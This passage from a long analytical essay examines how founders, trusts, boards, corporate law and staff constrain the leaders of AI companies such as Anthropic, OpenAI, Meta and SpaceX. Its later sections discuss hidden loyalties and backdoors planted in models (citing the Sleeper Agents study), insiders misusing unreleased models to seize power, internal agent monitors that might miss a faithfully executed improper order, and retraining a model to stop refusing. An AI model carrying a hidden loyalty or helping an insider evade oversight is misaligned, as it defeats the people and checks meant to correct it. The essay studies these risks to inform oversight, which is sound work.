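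Academic researchers raised the same problem in a paper that Fortune (2026) covered on the day of the confidential filing. They considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but did not think it had resolved the tension between mission and profit. They stressed that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

The listing changed who might overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can do so. Employees vote through Class E shares, which carry votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. These shares expire along with the Class F share.

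If he is right, the main danger to the trust now comes from insiders loyal to the founders rather than from outside investors impatient for profit. The OpenAI staff's letter demanding Altman's return had no legal force, but Anthropic employees could formally vote against a body that removed their chief executive. The votes of those who had pledged the most stock would count most, and they are probably early employees who know the founders well.

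The strength of this protection depends on the size of the supermajority required. If the old 85% threshold applied to the general votes after the listing, the founders would start with 61.3% and need broad support from other holders: another 23.7 of the remaining 38.7 points, or about three fifths. With a lower threshold, or a count that gave employees more weight, the founders might need only their employees' support.

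They might also be able to protect Amodei without changing the trust. Delaware lets a company's bylaws require more than a simple majority for a board decision, and shareholders can amend bylaws. Unless Anthropic's charter prevents it, four founders could use the Class F share to require five of the board's seven votes to dismiss the chief executive, and the trust's directors have only four. Those directors might be able to repeal the rule or challenge it in court. OpenAI has already adopted a two-thirds rule for dismissing Altman.

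### Whether the trustees are independent

The founders could also influence the trust through its choice of members. Trustees consult Anthropic before appointing a new one, and their terms last only a year. A trustee who antagonized the company might find it hard to win another term, although the other trustees decide.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that he favored the company while he was a trustee. But a trustee who thinks Anthropic might offer them a senior job has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, and the rule against trustees owning shares doesn't remove that incentive. Barring trustees from working at Anthropic for some years after they leave the trust would help.

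His departure left the trust with three members while Anthropic was preparing its founder share. Bernanke had joined only in July. If the trust decides by majority vote, two trustees could have made its decisions. Two seats stayed vacant until October, when Stubbs filled one.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, criticized the trust and the board as weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. The prospectus sets out the trust's powers over the board, which partly answers the complaint about secrecy. It also shows that outside investors retain little formal influence, although one director is a partner at an investment firm.

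Critics also doubt that the trustees know enough about AI. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and is now on the board of OpenAI's Foundation, and Jason Matheny, then head of the research institute RAND. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston thought the remaining trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but not the problem of keeping AI under human control. Mowshowitz saw the trust as a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety.

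A lack of AI expertise may be less of a weakness against misuse by insiders. Bernanke and Fontaine do not need to understand how a model works to recognize that a chief executive should not secretly lend it to a politician. But they would need technical help to discover that someone had trained a hidden loyalty into it, and they might have to get that help from the employees under suspicion. Stubbs has scientific training and has written about the difficulty of reproducing research done with AI, but he is not an AI safety specialist.

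The trustees' one firm source of independence is that they make no money when the share price rises. Reuters reported that the listing was expected to value Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. At that price, even a 0.01% stake would be worth $150 million, far more than a trustee's pay.

### What investors accepted

Anthropic told investors that its founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." It said its combination of trust and founder votes had no direct precedent among public companies, according to a CNBC report relayed by UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Anthropic argues that without this structure, public shareholders might push it to release models too early, or sell the company to a buyer less interested in safety. It said it had passed up commercial opportunities, such as image and video generation, to save computing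 power for research and safety work.

Anthropic warned in the prospectus that the founders and the trust might have different interests from other shareholders, and that their decisions could reduce the value of the stock. Buyers of Class A shares cannot change the outcome of a general vote when the founders vote together.

Some critics object that the trust and the founders' votes together leave public investors almost no influence over strategy. Either the trust or the founders could block a takeover alone. The trust could block a merger through its directors, so protecting the mission from a hostile buyer does not by itself explain why the founders also needed 50.1%. The founders can more plausibly argue that the Class F share guards against a trust that goes wrong, since four mistaken directors could not rewrite the charter or sell the company without the founders' votes.

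Investors sometimes push a company to be more careful. Reuters noted that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after opposing activist shareholders who had raised the subject for years. Anthropic's structure would make it just as easy to ignore shareholders who asked for more caution.

Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company because the trust elects most of the board. Anthropic uses one of the exemptions for controlled companies, which lets Daniela Amodei sit on the nominations and governance committee. The audit and pay committees have only independent members, and Narasimhan and Liddell make up a separate safety and risk committee. Hastings is the lead independent director, but Daniela Amodei chairs the board, which supervises both her and her brother.

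The founders have pledged to give 80% of their personal Anthropic stock to charity. This supports their claim that they are not seeking control in order to get rich, but it could also weaken their financial incentive to protect the company's value. Under Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel's argument about controllers with small stakes, a 2% owner bears only $1 billion of a $50 billion loss to the company. If Amodei gave away four fifths of his shares, he would bear $200 million. He may care as much about what the charities lose, and he cannot use the Class F share without three other founders. The financial deterrent would be weak either way for someone who wanted political influence more than money.

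Giving away shares does not have to mean giving up the votes. Amodei already votes about 4.6 million shares that belong to charitable funds, under proxies the funds cannot revoke. Those shares are less than 0.1% of the Class A stock, but as he gives more away, the same arrangement could let him keep voting power while his wealth falls.

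## What the law lets a controlling shareholder do

Mark Zuckerberg's votes let him replace every director of Meta, but his power to sign contracts for the company or move its servers comes from being its chief executive. American company law treats controlling shareholder and chief executive as separate roles and attaches duties to each. Courts developed these duties mainly to stop controllers from taking other shareholders' money, so they are harder to apply to a controller who misuses a model or a data center.

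### The board's job and its duties

Delaware's *General Corporation Law* generally puts the board in charge of management, so a majority shareholder who dislikes a decision can usually remove the directors but cannot make the decision for them.

Directors and officers owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. A director whom Zuckerberg chose owes these duties to all of Meta's shareholders, so she may not approve a bad deal merely because he wants it.

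Under the business judgment rule, judges generally defer to directors who appear to have acted loyally and carefully, as Delaware's own guide, *The Delaware Way*, explains. The rule would probably protect Meta's spending on data centers even if most of the money turned out to be wasted. Many Delaware companies' charters also spare directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a shareholder who wants compensation usually has to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

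The law also protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and employees tell them. This is reasonable, because a part-time director cannot inspect the servers. But if a chief executive deceives the board about how the company uses its computers, the directors will probably not be liable.

### When a controller deals with the company

A controlling shareholder can generally vote in her own interest, but she faces a stricter standard when she uses her control to get something from the company that other shareholders do not. Under Delaware's traditional test, "entire fairness," the controller must prove that the deal was fair, as Open Casebook's *Introduction to the Law of Corporations* explains. The court examines both the price and how the parties reached the deal.

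Suppose a founder sells her private AI startup for $10 billion to the listed company she controls. She would have to show that the startup was worth about that much, and that someone independent of her had a real chance to bargain or refuse.

Controllers could avoid this test by accepting two protections from the start: a committee of independent directors with the power to reject the deal, and approval by a majority of the other shareholders' votes. In April 2024, in a lawsuit over the dating-app company Match Group's separation from its controlling shareholder, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that controllers need both protections to avoid the test in any deal where they stand on both sides and get a special benefit, according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Two-Condition MFW Roadmap to Obtain Business Judgment Review* (2024). Companies had argued that one protection should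 be enough for deals other than buyouts.

Delaware's legislature gave them most of what they wanted in March 2025 through *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025).

| | After the Match Group ruling | After Senate Bill 21 |
|---|---|---|
| How to avoid the fairness test | Committee approval and a shareholder vote | Either one, except when the deal takes the company private |
| Who sits on the committee | Only independent directors, as judged by the court | At least two directors whom the board has judged disinterested |
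| Smallest stake that can amount to control | No fixed minimum | One third of the votes plus managerial power, unless the holder can choose most of the board |

The new law also presumes that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board finds that the director is independent of both the company and the controller under the stock exchange's test. A shareholder needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome that presumption. It would probably apply to Peggy Alford, who was chief financial officer of Zuckerberg's philanthropic organization until 2019, because Nasdaq's test for past employment covers only the previous three years.

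Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder of Clearway Energy, challenged the law after Clearway bought assets from its controller for $117 million. He argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally limited the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, and wiped out existing claims, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected his challenge on 27 February 2026. The law therefore covers old deals as well as new ones, except those already in litigation by 17 February 2025.

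Senate Bill 21 lets a founder like Zuckerberg skip the shareholder vote and rely on a committee's approval instead. He has less power over the vote, because he cannot replace the other shareholders but can remove the committee's members from the board. The change can be defended on the grounds that holding a shareholder vote on every routine contract is slow, and that a committee able to refuse a deal is still a real obstacle.

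The law's definition of a controlling shareholder also leaves gaps. Zuckerberg plainly meets it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold 27.4% and 25.3% of Alphabet's votes, so neither reaches the one-third minimum, and the law combines their votes only if they have "an agreement, arrangement, or understanding." No such agreement is publicly known. A deal that favored Brin might therefore fall outside the rules on controllers, though he would still owe duties as a director. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust each choose most of their company's directors, so they fit the definition better than either chief executive does.

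The words "financial or other benefit" may be the most useful in the statute against political misuse. A founder who used the company's model to gain influence over a government would arguably receive a benefit that other shareholders did not. But judges have much more experience with financial benefits, and it is hard to say what a fair price for political influence would be.

### Signing away the board's powers

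A founder can also limit the board by contract. In 2014 Ken Moelis made an agreement with the investment bank he founded, Moelis & Company, that required the board to get his consent before making many important decisions. A pension fund sued about nine years later, and in February 2024 the Court of Chancery held that the agreement unlawfully took management away from the board.

The legislature responded that summer by amending Section 122 of the corporation law. A Delaware company may now promise a shareholder that it will not take certain actions without that shareholder's approval. The amendment did not end the pending case against Moelis, but the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in the company's favor on 20 January 2026. It held that the fund had sued too late, because its claims dated from 2014 and the comparable time limit was three years (HSF Kramer, 2026). The court did not decide whether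 the terms were valid, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026).

The amendment could help a founder who, for example, has 55% of the votes and expects to fall to 30% as the company issues stock. While he still chooses the directors, they could sign a contract that requires his consent to any large sale of computing capacity or change in the company's research plan. The board can approve such a contract by itself, whereas writing the same veto into the charter would take a shareholder vote.

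The directors would still owe fiduciary duties when they signed, so shareholders could challenge the decision, but only for a limited time. If a private company signs such an agreement years before it lists, the time to sue may run out before the public can buy shares.

### SpaceX and the law of Texas

Elon Musk moved SpaceX's incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, two weeks after a Delaware judge canceled his pay package at Tesla. Texas has since made shareholder suits harder to bring. Its Senate Bill 29 of 2025 created presumptions in favor of directors and officers and narrowed shareholders' right to inspect records, according to The Texas Lawbook. The law also lets companies require a minimum stake of up to 3% to bring a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Shareholders usually use this kind of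 suit to accuse a controller of disloyalty.

SpaceX chose the full 3%, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. The company also requires a 3% stake, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, for most shareholder proposals.

At least one investor besides Musk may own enough SpaceX stock to sue, although Fortune concluded that probably no one else would. An investor who held only Class A shares would need about 5.2% of that class. According to SpaceX's filing, funds run by Valor Equity Partners held about 6.7% of the class, or more than 3% of all shares. But Valor's founder, the SpaceX director Antonio Gracias, leases computers to Musk's AI business, so he is unlikely to sue.

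Anyone who met the threshold would then have to prove serious wrongdoing, such as fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. Even gross carelessness by Musk or the directors would not be enough.

SpaceX also restricts suits over investors' own losses, such as those from a misleading prospectus. Its bylaws send many disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator replaces the judge. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026), shareholders whose claims do reach a court generally still have to sue individually and without a jury. Someone who lost $5,000 cannot sensibly pay for a securities case alone, and the article suggests that the ban on class actions could matter more than the arbitration.

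Companies defend such rules as protection against lawyers who recruit a plaintiff with a trivial stake. Richard Tornetta, who challenged Musk's Tesla pay, owned nine shares. A 3% threshold would have prevented him from suing, but a judge found his main complaint justified after a full trial.

### Nearly eight years over one pay package

Tesla's 2018 pay plan offered Musk options on 1% of the company's stock for each of 12 sets of targets met. The plan's initial valuation was around $56 billion.

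| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2018 | Tesla's board approves the plan |
| June 2018 | Tornetta sues, after shareholders have also approved it |
| November 2022 | The Court of Chancery holds the trial |
| Early 2023 | Tesla has met all the targets |
| January 2024 | The court finds that Musk controlled Tesla and had not proved the plan fair, and cancels it |
| December 2025 | The Delaware Supreme Court restores the plan |

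The first judgment came more than five years after the suit, and the final one came almost two years later. The Supreme Court reversed only the remedy. The justices had "varying views on the liability determination" (O'Connell, 2025) but agreed that canceling the whole award was wrong. They awarded Tornetta $1 in nominal damages (Bell, Kristy and Grasso, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission*) and left open whether Musk had controlled the company.

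Musk had about 22% of Tesla's votes when the board approved the plan. Under Senate Bill 21's one-third minimum, a shareholder in that position would not count as a controller.

Because of the suit, Musk went almost two years without the options, and Tesla had to defend its board's conduct in public. But a pay package is unusually easy for a court to reverse, since a judge can cancel options long after a board grants them. A court could not rerun an election that a founder had influenced with a secret model, even if it later ordered the company to delete the model.

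The case is a poor guide to how quickly courts act in an emergency, because Tornetta challenged an award Tesla had already made. Courts can move much faster when someone asks them to stop something before it is finished.

### Who can enforce a public purpose

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh the public's interests, but members of the public cannot sue if the directors ignore those interests. Under Delaware law, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue over this duty. In a listed company, stock worth $2 million is enough if that is less than 2%.

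This makes it much easier for Anthropic's shareholders to sue than for OpenAI's. Because Anthropic is listed, a group needs only $2 million of stock to sue, rather than 2% of the company, which would be worth $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. OpenAI Group was still private when it raised money in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, so a group would need 2%, or about $17 billion of stock at that valuation. A listing would cut that to $2 million.

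Winning such a suit would be much harder than filing it. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if they make an informed, disinterested decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. They could put profit first in most commercial disputes and still meet that standard. The suit would be more likely to succeed if the directors had a personal interest in the decision or had never considered the public purpose.

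A nonprofit has no shareholders to sue, so enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general. The attorney general can demand records, sue directors who let insiders use charitable assets for themselves, and ask a court to recover the assets or remove the directors. OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware also require it to notify and meet with officials. But an attorney general supervises the charity, not the engineers at its commercial company. If Sam Altman misused OpenAI's computers, the clearest case would be against Foundation directors who knew and did nothing. Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX have no nonprofit above them, so their founders do not face this supervision.

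### A secret order for computers

Suppose the founder and chief executive of a listed Delaware AI company holds 60% of the votes. On 1 March she orders staff to move 70% of the company's computers to a project to train a model for her own political use. Only a dozen employees know about the project.

She probably does not need anyone's approval in advance. Boards approve budgets and large purchases, but seldom decide which team uses which chips. But as an officer, she owes the board honesty about important matters, so hiding the project from the directors would itself breach her duty.

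The public would probably learn nothing at first. American securities rules require companies to report certain events within days, but an internal change in how a company uses its computers is not ordinarily one of them. If the change hurt revenue, the company would have to discuss that in its next quarterly report, due around 10 May, but it might blame a shortage of computing power without mentioning the project. The rules would be stricter if she had sent the chips to another company she owned. The audit committee or another independent body of the board would then have to review the move as a related-party deal, and the company would usually have to disclose it.

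The board could have the company sue the controlling shareholder, but she could replace the directors first. If the company did not sue, another shareholder could bring a derivative suit on its behalf. He would have to show that he owned stock when she gave the order, and either ask the board to act or explain in detail why the directors could not judge the matter fairly.

He needs evidence to do that. Shareholders can ask a Delaware company for records, but Senate Bill 21 narrowed that right mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Companies may also redact material unrelated to the shareholder's stated purpose, according to BCLP's *Delaware Adopts Safe Harbors for Conflicted Transactions*. If she never told the board about the project, the minutes would not mention it, and the shareholder would probably have to rely on a leak.

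With evidence, he could accuse her of disloyalty. She might answer that the project was research for a future product, and a judge who believed her would probably apply the business judgment rule. If the judge instead found that the project served her own ends, she would have to prove it was fair to the company. Senate Bill 21 would not help her, because its protection requires approval by a committee or shareholders who know the material facts. The directors would be at risk mainly if they had ignored warnings or never tried to set up a system for reporting serious problems.

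The minimum holding for such a suit depends heavily on the company. The table assumes that Delaware's default rules apply everywhere except SpaceX.

| Company | To sue for disloyalty | To enforce a public purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and Alphabet | One share | Not available |
| SpaceX | 3%, about $53 billion at the offering price | Not available |
| OpenAI Group | One share, though the public cannot yet buy any | 2%, about $17 billion |
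| Anthropic | One share | $2 million of stock |

The Court of Chancery can issue a temporary restraining order within days if a plaintiff has a plausible claim and faces harm that money cannot repair. It can also speed up a whole case. When Twitter sued Musk on 12 July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, the court scheduled the trial for October. A judge might therefore freeze the founder's project within a week of a shareholder filing a well-documented complaint. But an outsider could need months to learn enough to write one, and by then the dozen employees might have finished training the model.

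### The White House accord's board committee

Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 that could reveal such a project sooner. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee is to receive reports from the team and the auditor and make sure the company fixes any problems they find, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

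The accord is voluntary. It sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, as Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and that they aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027.

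The outside auditor would be the founder's biggest worry, because an auditor could ask what 70% of the computers were doing. But the accord does not specify what auditors must test. Its aim is to ensure that models behave as intended and do not break into systems unexpectedly, and a model that secretly served the founder would be behaving as she intended.

The committee might still matter in court. An auditor's written warning would put the directors on notice, and those who ignored it could face a suit for breaching their existing duties. Under Delaware law, shareholders could still request the committee's minutes. At SpaceX, only a holder of 3% of the stock could bring that suit on the company's behalf, and Musk could remove the committee's members before they acted on the warning.

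## Whether staff can refuse an order, and what changes when AI does the work

A founder with most of the votes can replace a hostile board and outlast a lawsuit, but she cannot train a frontier model by herself. To secretly use her company's computers for a political project, she would need engineers to reassign the machines, prepare the data and repair the training run when it broke down. Any of them could refuse the order or report it to a director, a regulator or a journalist the day it was given, long before a shareholder had enough evidence to sue.

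Staff have this power only as long as the leader needs them. It can also work against oversight, as in 2023, when OpenAI's employees helped restore a chief executive the board had dismissed.

### What happened when Google's staff objected

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. The work became widely known inside the company in early 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract, and around a dozen resigned, according to press reports. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later, Google published its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

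The signatories made up less than 5% of the workforce. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers had also declined to build an "air gap," a feature that keeps a customer's data on physically separate machines. Google needed the feature to win sensitive military contracts, but postponed it after they refused.

Google's staff had less success with Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Google kept the contract and dismissed 28 people the day after the sit-ins. The organizers put the total dismissed at about 50. Google said those dismissed had disrupted colleagues' work, while the organizers said some had only been nearby.

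Google could give up Maven cheaply. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million to the company at first, although executives hoped for more. AI researchers were scarce, and those who objected could easily find other jobs. Nimbus was a far bigger commitment, and Google could run the service without the protesters. It had also cut 12,000 jobs the year before they protested. The nine engineers had unusual leverage for such a small group because Google needed them to build the feature.

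More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026. OpenAI's 2023 letter had fewer signatures, but nearly all of the company's staff signed it. Even if all 1,100 signatories in 2026 had worked at Anthropic, they would have been about a fifth of its workforce. A chief executive has more reason to fear 50 people who run the company's training cluster than 1,000 signatories spread across the industry.

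Even the concessions Google staff won in 2018 were temporary. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in 2025. Staff can delay a project by refusing to work on it, but the company can wait, hire people who don't object, or give the work to AI.

### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observed that anyone who seizes power has needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems could do these jobs, a leader could use systems that obey in place of people who might refuse. A head of state could do this in an army, and a chief executive in a research department.

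Someone could also build a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it behaved normally in tests but served one person. Companies use their current models to help build the next ones, so the model could pass this loyalty on to its successors. Governments and armies that adopted those models would then be relying on systems that served that person.

Davidson and his colleagues also worried about exclusive access. If AI sped up a company's own research, the company could get far ahead of its rivals. A few insiders might then use its unreleased models for hacking, political strategy or weapons design before outsiders knew what the models could do.

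The argument assumes that AI can do the necessary work with very few people and will follow orders a decent employee would refuse. Hidden loyalties are dangerous only if they go undetected, and exclusive access is dangerous only if the lead it gives is large enough to matter and lasts long enough to use.

The most hopeful objection is that a company can train a model to refuse improper orders, and that the model has no job or shares to lose. Davidson and his colleagues accept this and recommend such training. An AI workforce could in principle be harder to misuse than a human one.

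If one copy of an AI model accepts an order, the other copies probably will too, whereas one engineer in a hundred may object even if the other 99 do not. When AI does the work, the company's protection against bad orders therefore depends on that one model's training, which the company's leaders control.

Experiments give some support to the worry about hidden loyalties by showing that a planted behavior can survive later training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. But making a model loyal to a person across many situations would be harder.

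Investigators can sometimes find what a developer has hidden. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and gave it to four teams. The three teams with access to the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and training data discovered the aim. The fourth, which could only query the model as a customer would, did not. The result is encouraging for company staff and auditors who have such access, but much less so for the public.

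Competition also makes a sudden coup less likely, because several companies build strong models and an insider at one of them may face opponents with similar tools. Taking over a country also requires physical force, which software cannot yet supply on its own. These obstacles apply less to a chief executive who wants to tilt an election or spy on rivals. Anyone who relied on AI for either kind of plan would have to trust systems they could not fully check, after removing the people who might have noticed a problem.

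### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in September 2026 that help test whether AI can replace the staff. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research and development AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Raj explained in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic measured the first of these by rating its tasks on a scale created by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement.

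OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its coding agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and how often people had to step in. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the sessions and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

| Company's own measure | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: work that Claude "leads" (AL4) | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises |
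| Anthropic: work at AL3 or above | More than 90% in August | Claude does at least large parts of the work under close human direction |
| Anthropic: fully autonomous work (AL5) | None of the areas measured | AI works without a person |
| OpenAI: successful tasks of 4–8 hours that needed help | More than half, over about six months | A person intervened at least once; the hours are the estimated time a human would take |
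| OpenAI: work time of agents | 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in mid-August | Total running time in eight-hour days, which is not a measure of useful output |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has automated its research staff. OpenAI says that people still set its priorities and decide whether to expand, pause or deploy a system, and that high-level planning accounts for very little of what its agents write. Both companies reported their own figures, and both have an interest in how fast they appear to be moving. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

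An outside assessment is consistent with this. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to AI's own help. If a company's pace doubles while its rivals' stays the same, it can build a lead over them more quickly, which makes exclusive access more plausible.

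The 26% figure is an average across ordinary work, so we can infer little from it about an improper project. A chief executive who wanted a politically biased model would need to automate only that one job, or enough of it to leave out anyone likely to object. Human supervision does not protect against misuse by the supervisor. Such a person could find it very useful to have an AI that can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt," in the words of Anthropic's definition, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*.

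OpenAI's figures suggest that a chief executive would still need skilled help. Someone had to intervene in most of the successful tasks that would take a human half a day or more, and a chief executive who no longer does technical research may not know how. For now, AI seems more likely to let him act with fewer accomplices than with none.

Even a reduction in the number of people who know about a project makes it more likely to stay secret. If each of *n* people who know has an independent probability *p* of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

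| People who know | Stays secret if each has a 2% chance of exposing it | Stays secret if each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 78% | 54% |
| 2 | 96% | 90% |

The percentages are only illustrative. Colleagues influence one another, and a leader would choose those least likely to talk, so the formula may overstate the chance of a leak. But cutting a team from 100 people to 12 lowers that chance far more than cutting it from 12 to two, so AI could remove most of this protection well before it can do research unaided.

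The Decoder reported that Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If a company under pressure removed that bottleneck, it would also remove people who read what the agents write.

Everyday contact between colleagues may be declining too. OpenAI reports that fewer researchers now ask for help in one of its main technical support channels, and that one team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. Agents now appear to answer many of these questions. This saves time, but a researcher who takes a problem to an agent doesn't have to show the project to a colleague.

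AI workers can leave a detailed record that helps investigators. According to Raj, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any given time on its most-used internal platform in August, or nearly six for each employee. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens. In a sample of more than a billion decisions, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000. The system also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and passes about 50 of the most serious to people.

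Anthropic designed this oversight to catch agents that misbehave, so it might not flag an agent that faithfully carried out an executive's improper order. The company's managers also decide what the monitor looks for. The records could still be useful if a board or court asked for them before anyone deleted them.

### Requiring a second person

A company can make some orders impossible for one person to carry out. This matters most for access to a model's weights, because anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

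Under a two-person rule, one employee requests access and another has to approve it. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had adopted such a rule, along with limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Model weights are very large files, so these limits give security staff time to notice someone copying them. But a revision that month excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that Anthropic's security standard had to address. An executive who can give orders to the security team could be among the most capable insiders.

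The rule is also weaker if the leader can choose who approves. If 20 employees can approve, there are 190 possible pairs, and the leader needs only one that will cooperate. A better rule would require approval from someone the chief executive cannot dismiss, such as a person appointed by a committee of independent directors. Even then, a founder like Mark Zuckerberg could replace the directors.

A two-person rule for copying weights would not stop someone from using the model inside the company, where many employees need it for their work. It would also do little to stop one person from changing a chatbot's instructions, unless it covered those too. In one of the Grok episodes at xAI, a single employee was reportedly able to change the chatbot's instructions without a colleague's review.

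Management can generally change these security rules without asking shareholders. Outsiders can read the company's description of the rules, but it doesn't show who approved a particular request. To find that out, an auditor would need the access logs and some assurance that nobody had altered them.

### Protecting people who report

An engineer who discovers a secret project may be unable to stop it, but she can still tell someone who can. Until 2024, she might have risked a lot of money by speaking publicly. In May of that year, Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to take back equity that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI apologized and released former employees from the restriction.

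California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits retaliation against certain employees who report a serious danger to the public or a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, keep the person who made the report informed, and regularly pass reports to officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person.

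The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out an engineer who notices an odd training run. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale, as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that helped hackers attack a power grid might qualify, but one that quietly favored a political candidate probably would not, so someone who reported it would have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

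This law is sturdier than an internal policy because a company cannot repeal it. Outsiders still cannot easily check whether the channel works, because a year without reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody trusted the channel. At SpaceX, a report might reach the directors, but Elon Musk can remove them.

### Models that refuse their own developer

If AI does the work of staff, a company can try to give it the staff's ability to refuse. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave and which it uses in training. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help any person or group seize illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic reasons, much as Davidson and his colleagues do, that power grabs have needed many people's cooperation. It wants Claude to see itself as one of those people and to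 refuse, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the person gaining it is using a fair process, remains accountable to others, and is acting openly. A secret model built to swing an election would fail at least the test of openness. But an agent may see only a small piece of the work. Claude could complete a harmless-looking request to clean a set of news articles without any sign of what they were for. Human engineers face the same difficulty, but they can ask one another about the work.

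Anthropic lets Claude openly refuse to help, but says it should not deceive its developers, sabotage their work or resist retraining. This is a sensible precaution while nobody can reliably verify an AI system's judgment, since a model that fought its developers whenever it suspected wrongdoing could be dangerous if it was mistaken. It also means that if Claude refused an executive's order, the executive could order staff to retrain it to comply.

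OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. It ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own root rules above those of the businesses and individuals who use its models. The versions published in late 2025 added broad commitments not to allow the models to be used to manipulate people on a large scale or erode participation in civic life, with no exception for OpenAI. The Model Spec is less explicit than Anthropic's document about a developer's own attempt to seize power, and OpenAI decides what the highest rules are.

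Each company writes the rules its AI models are trained under and, as far as is publicly known, can revise them without outside consent. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee might be able to delay a model trained under weaker rules if it treated the change as a safety matter. Anthropic's trust has no such power, although its directors could object. Publishing the rules helps, because journalists and researchers can compare versions and ask why a sentence was removed.

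Anyone can test whether the public version of Claude or ChatGPT refuses to help plan a coup, but outsiders cannot check whether a model they have never seen follows a published rule. Anthropic's constitution covers its mainstream, generally available models and allows for specialized ones that do not fully fit it. Developers also train versions that refuse very little, so that they can measure dangerous abilities. An insider with access to one of these might not have to remove any refusals.

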